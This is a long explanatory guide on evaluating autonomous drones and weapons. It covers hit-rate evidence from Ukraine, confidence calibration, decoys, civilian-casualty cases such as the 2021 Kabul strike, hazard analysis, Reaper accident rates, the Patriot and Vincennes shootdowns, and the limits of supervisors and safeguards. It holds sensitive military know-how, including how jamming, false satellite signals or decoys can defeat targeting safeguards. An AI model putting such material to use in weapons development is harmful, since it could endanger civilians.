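About a third of the objects must be targets for nine in ten of the machine's alarms to be right, compared with only about a tenth for the operator's.

The river drone's rate of nine correct reports in ten in clear weather therefore also depends on the traffic. Suppose that it reports 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly reports 10 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. If half of the vehicles at the crossing are military, nine in ten reports are correct. If civilians flee across the river and only one vehicle in ten is military, only half of the reports are correct, even though the weather and the software have not changed. The commander should ask the developer for the drone's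 sensitivity and specificity, then calculate the predictive value for the traffic she expects.

She should be wary of the word "accuracy", which usually means the share of all objects that a system classifies correctly. In the area with 20 targets, the machine's accuracy is 95 per cent, but software that never reported a target would score 98 per cent.

The commander also needs to know the machine's threshold setting. Most recognition software reports an object only if its score passes a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. For a fair comparison, testers can raise the machine's threshold until it finds 17 targets, the same number as the operator, and then count each one's false alarms.

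The machine and the operator may do better together than either does alone. If the operator checks only the machine's 68 alarms, and their mistakes are unrelated, the operator will confirm about 16 targets and will usually reject every false alarm. This takes 68 checks instead of 1,000. In practice, their mistakes will overlap, because a convincing decoy can fool both when they see the same image, so testers have to measure the pair together.

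### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known evidence that autonomy improves precision comes from Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the nose camera. Some now carry a terminal guidance module, which can cost less than $100. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and the software flies the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link.

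CSIS asked Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers how much this helps. Jajcay (2025) gives a baseline for manual flying in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, using statistics he kept during six months in an FPV team. Nover relays estimates that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* report on TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

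| Who supplied the figure | Manual | Guided | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and companies, to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Successful engagements, from interviews |
| Jajcay, for one team | 43% | none | Sorties that hit the intended target and exploded |
| Unnamed official, in Nover | 30–50% | 80% (predicted) | Hits |
| Brigades, in DroneXL | 20% | 80% | Hits, in preliminary data |
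| 412th Brigade, in UAS Vision | none | About 50% | Successes in the first 20 combat uses |

Guidance appears to help, but these figures don't establish by how much. The manual rates differ partly because people counted different things. Jajcay's 43 per cent leaves out missions that his team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference, and including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. The rates also vary with pilots' skill. CSIS's interviewees said that most cheap FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reached 30 to 50 per cent. A guided success rate of 75 per cent is at least five times the rate for most missions, but only one and a half times the highest rate in the skilled pilots' range. CSIS also reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but the success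 rates already imply roughly those numbers, so they add little independent support.

Guided systems also seem to hit less often in combat than in tests. TFL-1 hit its target in all ten early test launches, but in only about half of the 412th Brigade's first 20 combat uses. With so few uses, the true combat rate could be from about 27 to 73 per cent.

Much of the improvement probably comes from getting through jamming. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the sorties Jajcay counted. If guidance had saved all of those drones and they had all hit, his team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent, close to the guided rates in CSIS's interviews. The real gain would have been smaller, because some drones must have lost their link before the pilot could see a target. In about a tenth of sorties, the drone reached the target but its warhead failed to explode, which better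 guidance can't fix.

The figures do not show that software steers better than a person with a good link, because a pilot using a fibre-optic cable would also avoid the jamming. Software may steer better against moving targets, because it avoids the link's delay. CSIS's interviewees put that delay at two to three seconds for FPV drones, during which a truck at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 to 30 metres.

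Most of these numbers come from people who make, buy or use the modules. Litnarovych quotes The Fourth Law's chief executive as saying that TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective. Defence Matters pointed out that the module's headline results lacked independent verification and that no data had been published on how often it locks on to the wrong thing.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a more uniform trial that Ukraine has since held. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company needed two hits in at most three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

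Using the same scenario and pass mark for everybody is an improvement on collecting brigades' estimates. But a drone that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, so a pass does not establish a hit rate of 80 per cent. The ministry mentions no manually flown drones for comparison, and no decoys or civilian vehicles. It also says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but that number would rise as troops received more modules even if the hit rate did not improve.

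### Who chose the target

In most of the Ukrainian cases a person picked the target, so the hit rates measure only the final approach. According to CSIS, a pilot using VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, searches the area, confirms the target on an enlarged picture and activates the lock. The drone descends on the selected point without further input, although the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works. CSIS found that such systems were likely to hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point.

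Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike decision to an operator, and one said this was to protect civilians. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for long-range strikes, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that onboard software identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). If a planner sends a drone to an airfield and its software decides which aircraft to hit, the planner has made only part of the targeting decision. A test of such a drone has to count the times the software picks the wrong target as well as the times the drone misses.

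*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone selected its own target, using a map that people had drawn, and struck it successfully. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, claims both that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal relays a report that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers for the first time. Whichever account is right, a successful strike does not show how often the same software would choose the wrong target.

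An invented example shows why the two rates need separate tests. Software chooses the right object half the time, as the river drone does in smoke, and hits whatever it chooses 80 per cent of the time. In 100 launches it hits 40 real targets and 40 other objects. A remote pilot chooses the right object 95 per cent of the time but hits the chosen object only 40 per cent of the time, so 100 launches hit 38 real targets and 2 other objects. The software's hit rate is twice the pilot's, but it hits about the same number of real targets and 20 times as many other objects.

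Guidance that keeps working without a link also affects the harm around a target. If a child walks into view after the drone locks on, the pilot may be able to steer it away, but only while the link still works. Without the link, the drone will continue its attack unless its designers gave it a way to recognise the change and break off.

### Confidence scores

Recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each report, such as "tracked vehicle, 92 per cent". In a common design, the software calculates a value for each of its labels and scales the values to add up to 100 per cent. If its only labels are tank, lorry and car, it must divide the 100 per cent among them even when the camera is pointing at a haystack. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that one label fitted much better than the others, which is different from a 92 per cent chance that the label is right.

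To check whether the confidence scores match actual accuracy, testers group the reports by score, determine what each object was, and compare each group's average score with its share of correct reports. The table shows this comparison for 200 invented reports from the river drone.

| Conditions | Average confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 80 | 76 | 95% |
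| Clear | 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Smoke and netting | 95% | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Smoke and netting | 70% | 40 | 17 | 43% |

In clear weather, the artillery officer can trust the scores. Under smoke and netting they are far too high, and accepting only the high-confidence reports raises the share that are correct only from 50 to 55 per cent. Testers who pooled the results from both conditions would find that 78 per cent of the high-confidence reports were correct, and might wrongly conclude that the scores were somewhat too high in all weather.

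Engineers can rescale the scores to match the results, but a correction based on results in clear weather won't fix the scores in smoke. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If the software scored every report at 70 per cent and was right 70 per cent of the time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the officer decide which reports to check first.

The standard example of misplaced confidence is a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports that an experimental targeting program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When the program received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but its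 confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

Mary Cummings explained that software becomes brittle when too many of its training images come from one viewpoint and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Military developers find this hard to correct because pictures of enemy missiles are scarcer than pictures of pedestrians, so some train their software partly on artificial images.

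In the test Simpson described, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Simpson did not say how many images the program was tested on or how well a person did on the same ones. According to the original article, the 25 per cent came from a test with data from a second sensor, although Military Times later described it as a result "in real conditions". The program was experimental and is now five years old, so its score is a poor guide to current software. The test is still worth copying. If jamming might force the river drone to fly twice as high as usual, the staff can fly it at that height over known vehicles and see whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

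### Decoys, camouflage and bad weather

Newer evidence from Ukraine is mixed. CSIS says that AI-powered software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It also says that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage confuse both recognition software and operators, and that software which performs well in controlled settings becomes less precise in real combat. The study gives no error rates for software or operators, so it does not show which is harder to fool.

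The distances it reports do show how much conditions matter. Recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. Fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on recent battlefield data as the enemy changes its methods, so a decoy test from last spring may not reflect the current software or decoys.

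Decoys can reduce precision most for the observer who previously raised the fewest false alarms. Suppose the enemy adds 40 decoys to an area with 20 real targets, and the machine and the operator each mistake 20 of the decoys for targets. The share of the machine's alarms that are correct falls from 28 to 22 per cent, and the operator's share falls from 63 to 36 per cent. The operator is still more precise, but by much less, so a trial without decoys may exaggerate the advantage of a careful human crew.

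A thermal camera can help distinguish real vehicles from decoys. The X10D, a reconnaissance drone sold by the American company Skydio, has one that measures temperature differences, so an operator can judge whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned. A plywood tank should appear cold unless the enemy heats it, for example with a stove. A useful local test would show the software and a human crew the same scene, with real vehicles under netting, heated and unheated decoys, and farm machinery.

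### When remote crews choose wrongly

People misidentify targets too, even with hours of video and a working link. On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. American forces had followed the car for about eight hours and believed that its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

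Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. In November 2021 he blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. He also said the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though viewers could easily have missed it.

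The missile hit the car, so the weapon was precise in the narrow sense. The people watching had recognised the car but misjudged what its driver was doing, and had not realised children were nearby. Software that recognises vehicles would not have corrected the misjudgement, because a program set to find a white Toyota would have found this one. Software that detects people might have helped by drawing attention to a child, if somebody had time to act on the alert.

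Mistakes can also occur before anyone looks through a camera. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the error to failures in outdated target databases, including a missed note that the site was a school. Critics of the campaign blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. Some targeting specialists instead hope that automated checks against public maps would flag such sites for a person to review. More accurate guidance would not have helped, whether the cause was outdated data or overreliance on AI.

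Commanders cannot calculate an error rate for remote crews from known mistakes. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day, and most strikes never receive such scrutiny. To get a rate she can compare with the river drone's, the brigade commander needs a trial in which the testers place every vehicle themselves and count the crew's false alarms as carefully as the drone's.

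## Judging safety

A commander who is told that an autonomous system is safer than a remote operator should ask who is safer and from which dangers. A system that never mistakes a tractor for a tank can still fall on a village, explode while soldiers load it or stray across a border.

### Who bears the harm

| Harm | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Accident | Anyone beneath or beside the vehicle |
| Attack on friendly forces or civilians | People who usually don't know that the system is there |
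| Unintended escalation | Troops and civilians on both sides |
| Danger to the system's own crew | Soldiers who load, launch and recover it, and an operator whose radio signal gives away her position |

In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the term for the harm in the second row was "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists quotes the definition, which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. It also covers unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike that hits the intended tank can still be an unintended engagement.

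In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) cite a RAND estimate that supply convoys would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than they do now if soldiers rode only in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks followed. The estimate does not include the risk to civilians, such as a child who runs into the road between two trucks. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to Konaev and colleagues, its software had recognised pedestrians accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as jaywalkers.

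Organisations may also accept more risk when nobody is on board. Air Force rules require a check flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft but not for Reapers, according to Task & Purpose. Skipping the check flight may be a sensible way to save flying time, but a falling Reaper is as dangerous to people on the ground as a crewed aircraft of the same weight.

The absence of a crew can also calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An autonomous drone that fires across a ceasefire line could worsen a crisis, because the other side can't tell whether a person ordered the attack.

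### A hazard analysis for an armed river drone

MIL-STD-882E is the Pentagon's standard procedure for finding and reducing hazards. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 edition as current. Developers must also use it to assess the hazards of autonomy and AI, according to AcqNotes. According to a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association, the analysis should cover hardware, software, users and surroundings, and draw on accidents with similar systems.

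Suppose that the developer now offers the brigade an armed version of the river drone. It may attack vehicles inside a marked box while a supervisor watches, which makes it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. An analysis of one hazard has five steps:

1. Name the harm. The drone kills a farmer on his tractor. The standard puts any death in its worst severity category, "catastrophic".
2. Name the hazardous action. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps here. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the system gives it wrongly, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The drone might attack a tractor, fail to break off when a child appears, fire after a bus has taken the tank's place, or keep attacking after a ceasefire.
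3. Find the causes. Smoke may hide the tractor's shape. STPA also looks for accidents in which no part breaks, such as a correct warning that arrives too late.
4. Choose safeguards. The standard prefers removing a hazard by design to adding a protective device, a device to a warning, and a warning to training or written procedures. A lock that disables the weapon in smoke is therefore better than an order to be careful.
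5. Estimate the remaining risk, and decide whether anyone should accept it.

The numbers in this last step are invented. In a month, the drone selects 20 objects in clear weather and 20 in smoke. At its usual error rates, 2 of the choices in clear weather and 10 of those in smoke are wrong. The smoke lock works nine times in ten, so it misses 1 of the 10 wrong choices in smoke. Together with the 2 in clear weather, that leaves 3 wrong attacks. If the supervisor stops one in three, 2 remain. If people are near one in four of the wrongly chosen objects, the drone will endanger somebody about once every two months. Under the standard, a catastrophic harm that occurs this often is a high risk, and the brigade commander would have good reason to refuse the weapon and keep the unarmed drone.

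NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) explains that the standard treats software separately because engineers can seldom calculate a program's chance of failure from past records. Instead, they rank each function by how much control it has over a hazard and test those with the most control most thoroughly. The top category is for software that can cause an accident before anyone or anything can intervene. The river drone's recognition software would need far more testing if it fired a weapon than if it sent reports to the artillery officer. The supervisor at the river has no link for about half of each watch, so her ability to step in would be weak grounds for a developer to claim a lower category.

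The same five steps apply to the other harms:

| Harm | Hazardous action | Cause | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly scouts die | Drone attacks their vehicle | They crossed the river early | Radio beacon on each vehicle | Beacon loses power |
| Fighting spreads | Drone fires beyond a ceasefire line | Enemy sends false satellite signals | Second way of navigating | Second method drifts |
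| Loader loses a hand | Warhead arms on the ground | Faulty switch | Warhead arms only after a set flying time | Drone lands with a live warhead |
| Villager dies | Drone falls on a house | Worn propeller | Route over fields | Wind or jamming moves it off the route |

### Accident rates for Predator and Reaper

Analysts can take the probabilities of ordinary crashes from accident records. The US Air Force counts Class A mishaps, now defined as accidents that destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $2.5 million. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) lists the Reaper's mishaps and flying hours by year and quotes an early loss rate for the Predator, its smaller predecessor. AVweb's *Accident Rates* gives a Predator figure for 2009. The table adds Air Force statistics from 2014 for the Predator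 and the F-16, a crewed fighter.

| Aircraft | Period | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 2001–2005 | 14.2 (aircraft lost) |
| Predator | 2009 | 7.5 |
| Predator | 2009–2013 | 4.8 |
| Reaper | 2009–2013 | 3.2 |
| Reaper | 2014–2017 | 2.5 |
| F-16 | 2009–2013 | 2.0 |

Both drones became much safer, as new aircraft usually do. The Reaper had 39 Class A mishaps in its first 1.09 million hours, while the F-16 had 73 in its first 1.02 million. But the F-16 had flown those hours by the mid-1980s, when Air Force flying was generally more dangerous. The F-22, a newer fighter, had a slightly lower mishap rate than the Reaper when each had flown 225,000 hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann found no significant difference between those two aircraft, but they tested cumulative rates instead of accident counts, so the raw numbers are a better guide than their test result.

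A single year's mishap rate is unreliable. The Reaper had ten mishaps in fiscal 2015 (5.0 per 100,000 hours) and four in fiscal 2017 (1.4 per 100,000 hours). Four mishaps in that many hours are compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 3.5, so a developer could make almost any new system look good or bad by choosing which Reaper year to compare it with. To show a rate below 2.5 at 95 per cent confidence, a new drone would have to fly about 120,000 hours, or 20,000 of the brigade's six-hour watches, without a Class A mishap.

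Developers often argue that software will prevent accidents because people cause most of them. Four studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann reviewed attribute between 42 and 79 per cent of drone mishaps to human factors. The 79 per cent figure comes from 42 accidents between 1993 and 2003, mostly involving early Predators. The 42 per cent figure comes from 52 serious Predator and Reaper accidents between 2004 and 2012. Operator error was the main cause in only 59 per cent of the cases in this second group that involved human error. Perfect software in the operator's place would therefore have removed the main cause of about a quarter of the 52 accidents.

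It is also hard to separate human error from poor design. In June 2016 a crew took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet without realising that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they engaged the autopilot, the aircraft climbed. The pilot suspected a malfunction and took manual control with a command that also switched off stall protection. He reduced power, went back to his checklist and missed the stall warnings, and the Reaper spiralled into the ground. Investigators blamed the pilot for prioritising the wrong tasks and failing to recover from the stall, but an engineer could reasonably blame a handover that let the crew engage the autopilot without noticing its minimum altitude.

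In March 2013 a crew in North Dakota kept a Predator near a storm for half an hour longer than planned because an Afghan base expected an attack. Lightning destroyed the aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew's own safety may have influenced the decision, but the investigators found that human factors played no part.

### Automatic landing

Automatic landing should provide good evidence about autonomy because it replaces a remote pilot in one dangerous task. The Army's Shadow and Sky Warrior drones were already landing this way in 2009, guided by ground radar, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). A General Atomics executive told FlightGlobal that most accidents happen during take-off or landing and that automation reduces the chance of human error. This is plausible, but he was in charge of marketing and gave no accident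 rates.

Testers finished trials of the Reaper's automatic takeoff and landing system, including landings after a lost link, in October 2020, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* reports that an attack squadron became the first in the Air Force's main drone wing to use the system on 3 August 2021. The Air Force's public Reaper data stop at the end of that fiscal year, about eight weeks later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't compare the years before and after the squadron began using the system. An analyst with access to the records should count landing accidents per 1,000 landings rather than per flight hour, because a 20-hour flight and a two-hour flight each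 end in one landing.

Automation can cause accidents of its own. In December 1999, a Global Hawk, which taxied, took off and landed by itself, ran off the pavement when it tried to taxi at 155 knots, the speed set in its mission plan. A pilot would be very unlikely to have made that mistake.

Many accidents have nothing to do with who is flying. The Reaper in the Mediterranean accident lost its propeller after a ring with a history of excessive wear failed, and a damaged wire caused a crash in 2025. Replacing the pilots with software would probably not have changed either outcome. Few comparable investigations of autonomous craft are public, though these craft also have accidents. In 2025, a Navy drone boat under tow off California suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it.

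### What the rates leave out

Class A rates exclude losses to enemy action. Task & Purpose counted 12 Reapers lost in non-combat accidents since 2021, and militias in the Middle East have shot down more. The cost threshold for a Class A accident also rose from $1 million to $2 million in about 2010, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*. Raising the threshold removes some accidents from the count, though inflation adds others.

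An accident rate already accounts for hours flown, so flying more hours doesn't excuse a high rate. A Predator commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was unfair to call his fleet's accident rate high, because the fleet flew about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. The extra hours explain only why people heard about so many crashes.

The most important omission from a flight-accident rate is harm to the people a working aircraft attacks. The rate would not include the 2021 Kabul strike, because the drone flew normally. A system could therefore have half the Reaper's crash rate and still kill more civilians.

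### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two of the best-documented attacks on friendly aircraft by a highly automated weapon happened at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. The weapon was Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

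Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar showed a missile coming straight at them.

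The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the computer's classification of the aircraft and the impact, which may include more than the crew's decision time. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

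British investigators found several other contributory factors:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and no cockpit warning told its crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
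- Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries into account when they set the aircraft's route home.
- Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on Iraqi threats or on false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Hawley investigated both cases for the Army Research Laboratory and found, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Developers had not fully fixed the fault, and training and procedures did not account for it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them by rote drill. Years of added automation had changed the operators' job from controlling the system to supervising it, without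 a matching change in their training. An Army board called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the missile defence a substantial success because no attacking missile caused damage or deaths. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged, and that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one misclassification per million observations would look excellent in a test report, but it would produce three dangerous errors in three million observations.

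The Defense Science Board recommended better IFF, better sharing of the air picture, and more control for operators. More control alone would not have been enough, since people had made the decision to fire on the Tornado. They needed a source of information that could contradict the computer, and training to look for it.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Somebody also linked it to an IFF code associated with an Iranian F-14.

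The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the error to stress and to crew members who unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The display made the data easier to misread, because an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

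Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado and its crew accepted the mistake, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data. Requiring people to make the final decision would not have prevented either disaster, and requiring them to follow the machine might have saved only the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. To test a crew and a machine together, trainers should therefore include cases in which the machine is wrong and cases in which it is right but the situation suggests otherwise.

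### Whether a supervisor can stop an attack

A supervisor can make a system safer only if she has time to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, transmit the command and stop the attack before the harm occurs.

Suppose the armed river drone sends the supervisor an alert with a picture when it selects a vehicle, then waits 10 seconds before it fires. Its small missile flies for 12 seconds and can turn towards empty ground until 3 seconds before impact. She therefore has 10 + 12 − 3 = 19 seconds to call off the strike. The table shows how she might use them, again with invented figures.

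| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The alert and picture reach her screen | 1 | 1 |
| She notices the alert | 5 | 6 |
| She examines the picture and decides | 9 | 15 |
| Her command reaches the drone | 1 | 16 |
| The missile turns away | 1 | 17 |

She succeeds with 2 seconds to spare. But if another drone's alert arrives just before this one and she spends 9 seconds on it, she needs 26 seconds and is 7 seconds too late. If jamming cuts the link after the alert, her command never reaches the drone.

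The operator also has to recognise the mistake. Suppose the link works half the time, she is quick enough in three cases out of four, and she recognises four in five wrong targets. She then stops 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30 per cent, of the wrong attacks, which is a useful reduction, but the other 70 per cent still go ahead.

Uber's self-driving car accident shows that a human safeguard can fail even when there is time to act. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

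The designers could instead make the drone wait for the supervisor's approval. A slow answer or a broken link would then make the brigade miss a target, rather than let a wrong attack go ahead. But the drone could not attack during jamming, which removes much of the reason for buying an autonomous weapon. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many enemy vehicles cross during jamming and how many civilians are nearby.

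Before counting a supervisor as a safeguard, a commander can have trainers insert wrong targets into an ordinary night watch without warning. The trainers should record how many of these targets the supervisor rejects and how long each rejection takes. The slowest tenth of the response times is more informative than the average, because a single late response can kill somebody.

### Area limits, time limits and abort commands

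Technical safeguards can work without a supervisor's attention, and they matter most when the communications link is down. Directive 3000.09 requires some of them, such as limits on area and time. Any of these safeguards can fail.

| Safeguard | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | False satellite signals put the drone in the wrong place, or civilians enter the box | Disturb its navigation near the boundary |
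| Time limit | The scene changes before the time runs out | Move friendly vehicles into the box halfway through |
| Abort command | Jamming blocks it, it arrives too late, or the enemy forges one | Send it at different stages of an attack, with and without jamming |
| Self-deactivation | The warhead stays live after the drone shuts down | Recover the drones and inspect the fuzes |

An area limit needs a margin for navigation error and missile range. Suppose a village lies 1,000 metres from the edge of the drone's box, jamming can shift the drone's estimate of its position by 300 metres, and its missile can travel 800 metres. A drone that registers its position as just inside the box could be 300 metres outside it and hit a target 1,100 metres beyond the edge, in the village. The staff should move the edge farther from the village, or forbid the drone to fire at anything outside the box and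 check that it measures the target's position accurately.

A time limit has to match how fast the situation on the ground can change. Six hours may suit a drone that takes pictures, but refugees could reach the crossing 20 minutes after an armed drone takes off. An abort command can't reach the drone during jamming, so the staff might set it to lock its weapon whenever it loses the link for more than a few seconds. The enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming the link, but couldn't make it attack anyone that way.

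Several safeguards can also share one weakness. If an area limit and a ban on firing near friendly positions each fail independently once in 100 flights, both fail on the same flight once in 10,000. But if both depend on satellite navigation, one jammer can defeat them together, and the rate at which both fail may be close to one in 100. A safeguard that doesn't rely on satellite navigation, such as a clock that locks the weapon, protects better against that jammer.

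Self-deactivation shifts some of the risk to people who arrive later. If the fuze fails to disarm in 1 per cent of cases, 500 drones that shut down without attacking will leave about five live warheads in the fields, where farmers or engineers may find them.

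## Judging reliability

Reliability is the chance that a system will do its task for a stated time under stated conditions. Developers often leave out the time and conditions when they describe reliability, even though a drone that completes nearly every six-hour watch in dry weather may seldom complete a 24-hour watch in fog. Reliability also differs from safety. An armed drone that locks its weapon whenever the link fails is safer for nearby villagers but less reliable for a commander who needs the weapon during jamming.

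### Mean time between failures

Engineers often summarise reliability as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total operating hours divided by the number of failures. If failures occur at a steady average rate, this formula gives the chance of completing a mission of length *t* without one:

R = exp(−t / MTBF)

Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 hours and has ten failures, which gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours. A drone would then complete a 24-hour mission with probability exp(−0.24), or about 79 per cent, and a six-hour watch with probability 94 per cent. Only 37 per cent of drones would last 100 hours, so the MTBF is not the time a drone will usually run. To complete 95 per cent of its 24-hour missions, a drone would need an MTBF of about 470 hours.

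These figures apply only to a drone that is fit to launch. If it is fit 75 per cent of the time, the commander can expect about 59 per cent of the 24-hour missions she orders to be completed.

A remotely operated drone needs a working aircraft, link and crew, while an autonomous one needs a working aircraft and software. If aircraft faults alone cause 21 per cent of missions to fail, even perfect software cannot raise the completion rate above 79 per cent. The commander should also ask which failures the developer counted. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey of how drones fail, describes software crashes that freeze or restart the onboard computer or shut down critical flight functions. If the computer that recognises vehicles froze but the drone flew home safely, the developer may have recorded the mission as a success.

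The formula suits parts that wear out better than it suits software. An old bearing is more likely to fail than a new one, but a fleet has bearings of many ages and mechanics keep replacing them, so the number of failures per hour stays fairly steady. Software does not wear out, but it fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, and it will probably fail again in the same situation. A thousand hours over familiar ground are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in its first minute in an unfamiliar scene.

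Suppose that all ten failures in those 1,000 hours happened during 20 hours of river fog. The overall MTBF is still 100 hours, but in fog it is two hours, and a six-hour watch succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. In clear weather the drone flew 980 hours without a failure. The commander needs separate figures for fog and clear weather, because the average overstates the drone's reliability in fog and understates it in clear weather.

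### Twenty drones with the same fault

If a brigade sends out twenty drones that each fail on 5 per cent of missions, it will lose an average of one drone per mission. That average does not show whether the drones will fail one at a time or all together.

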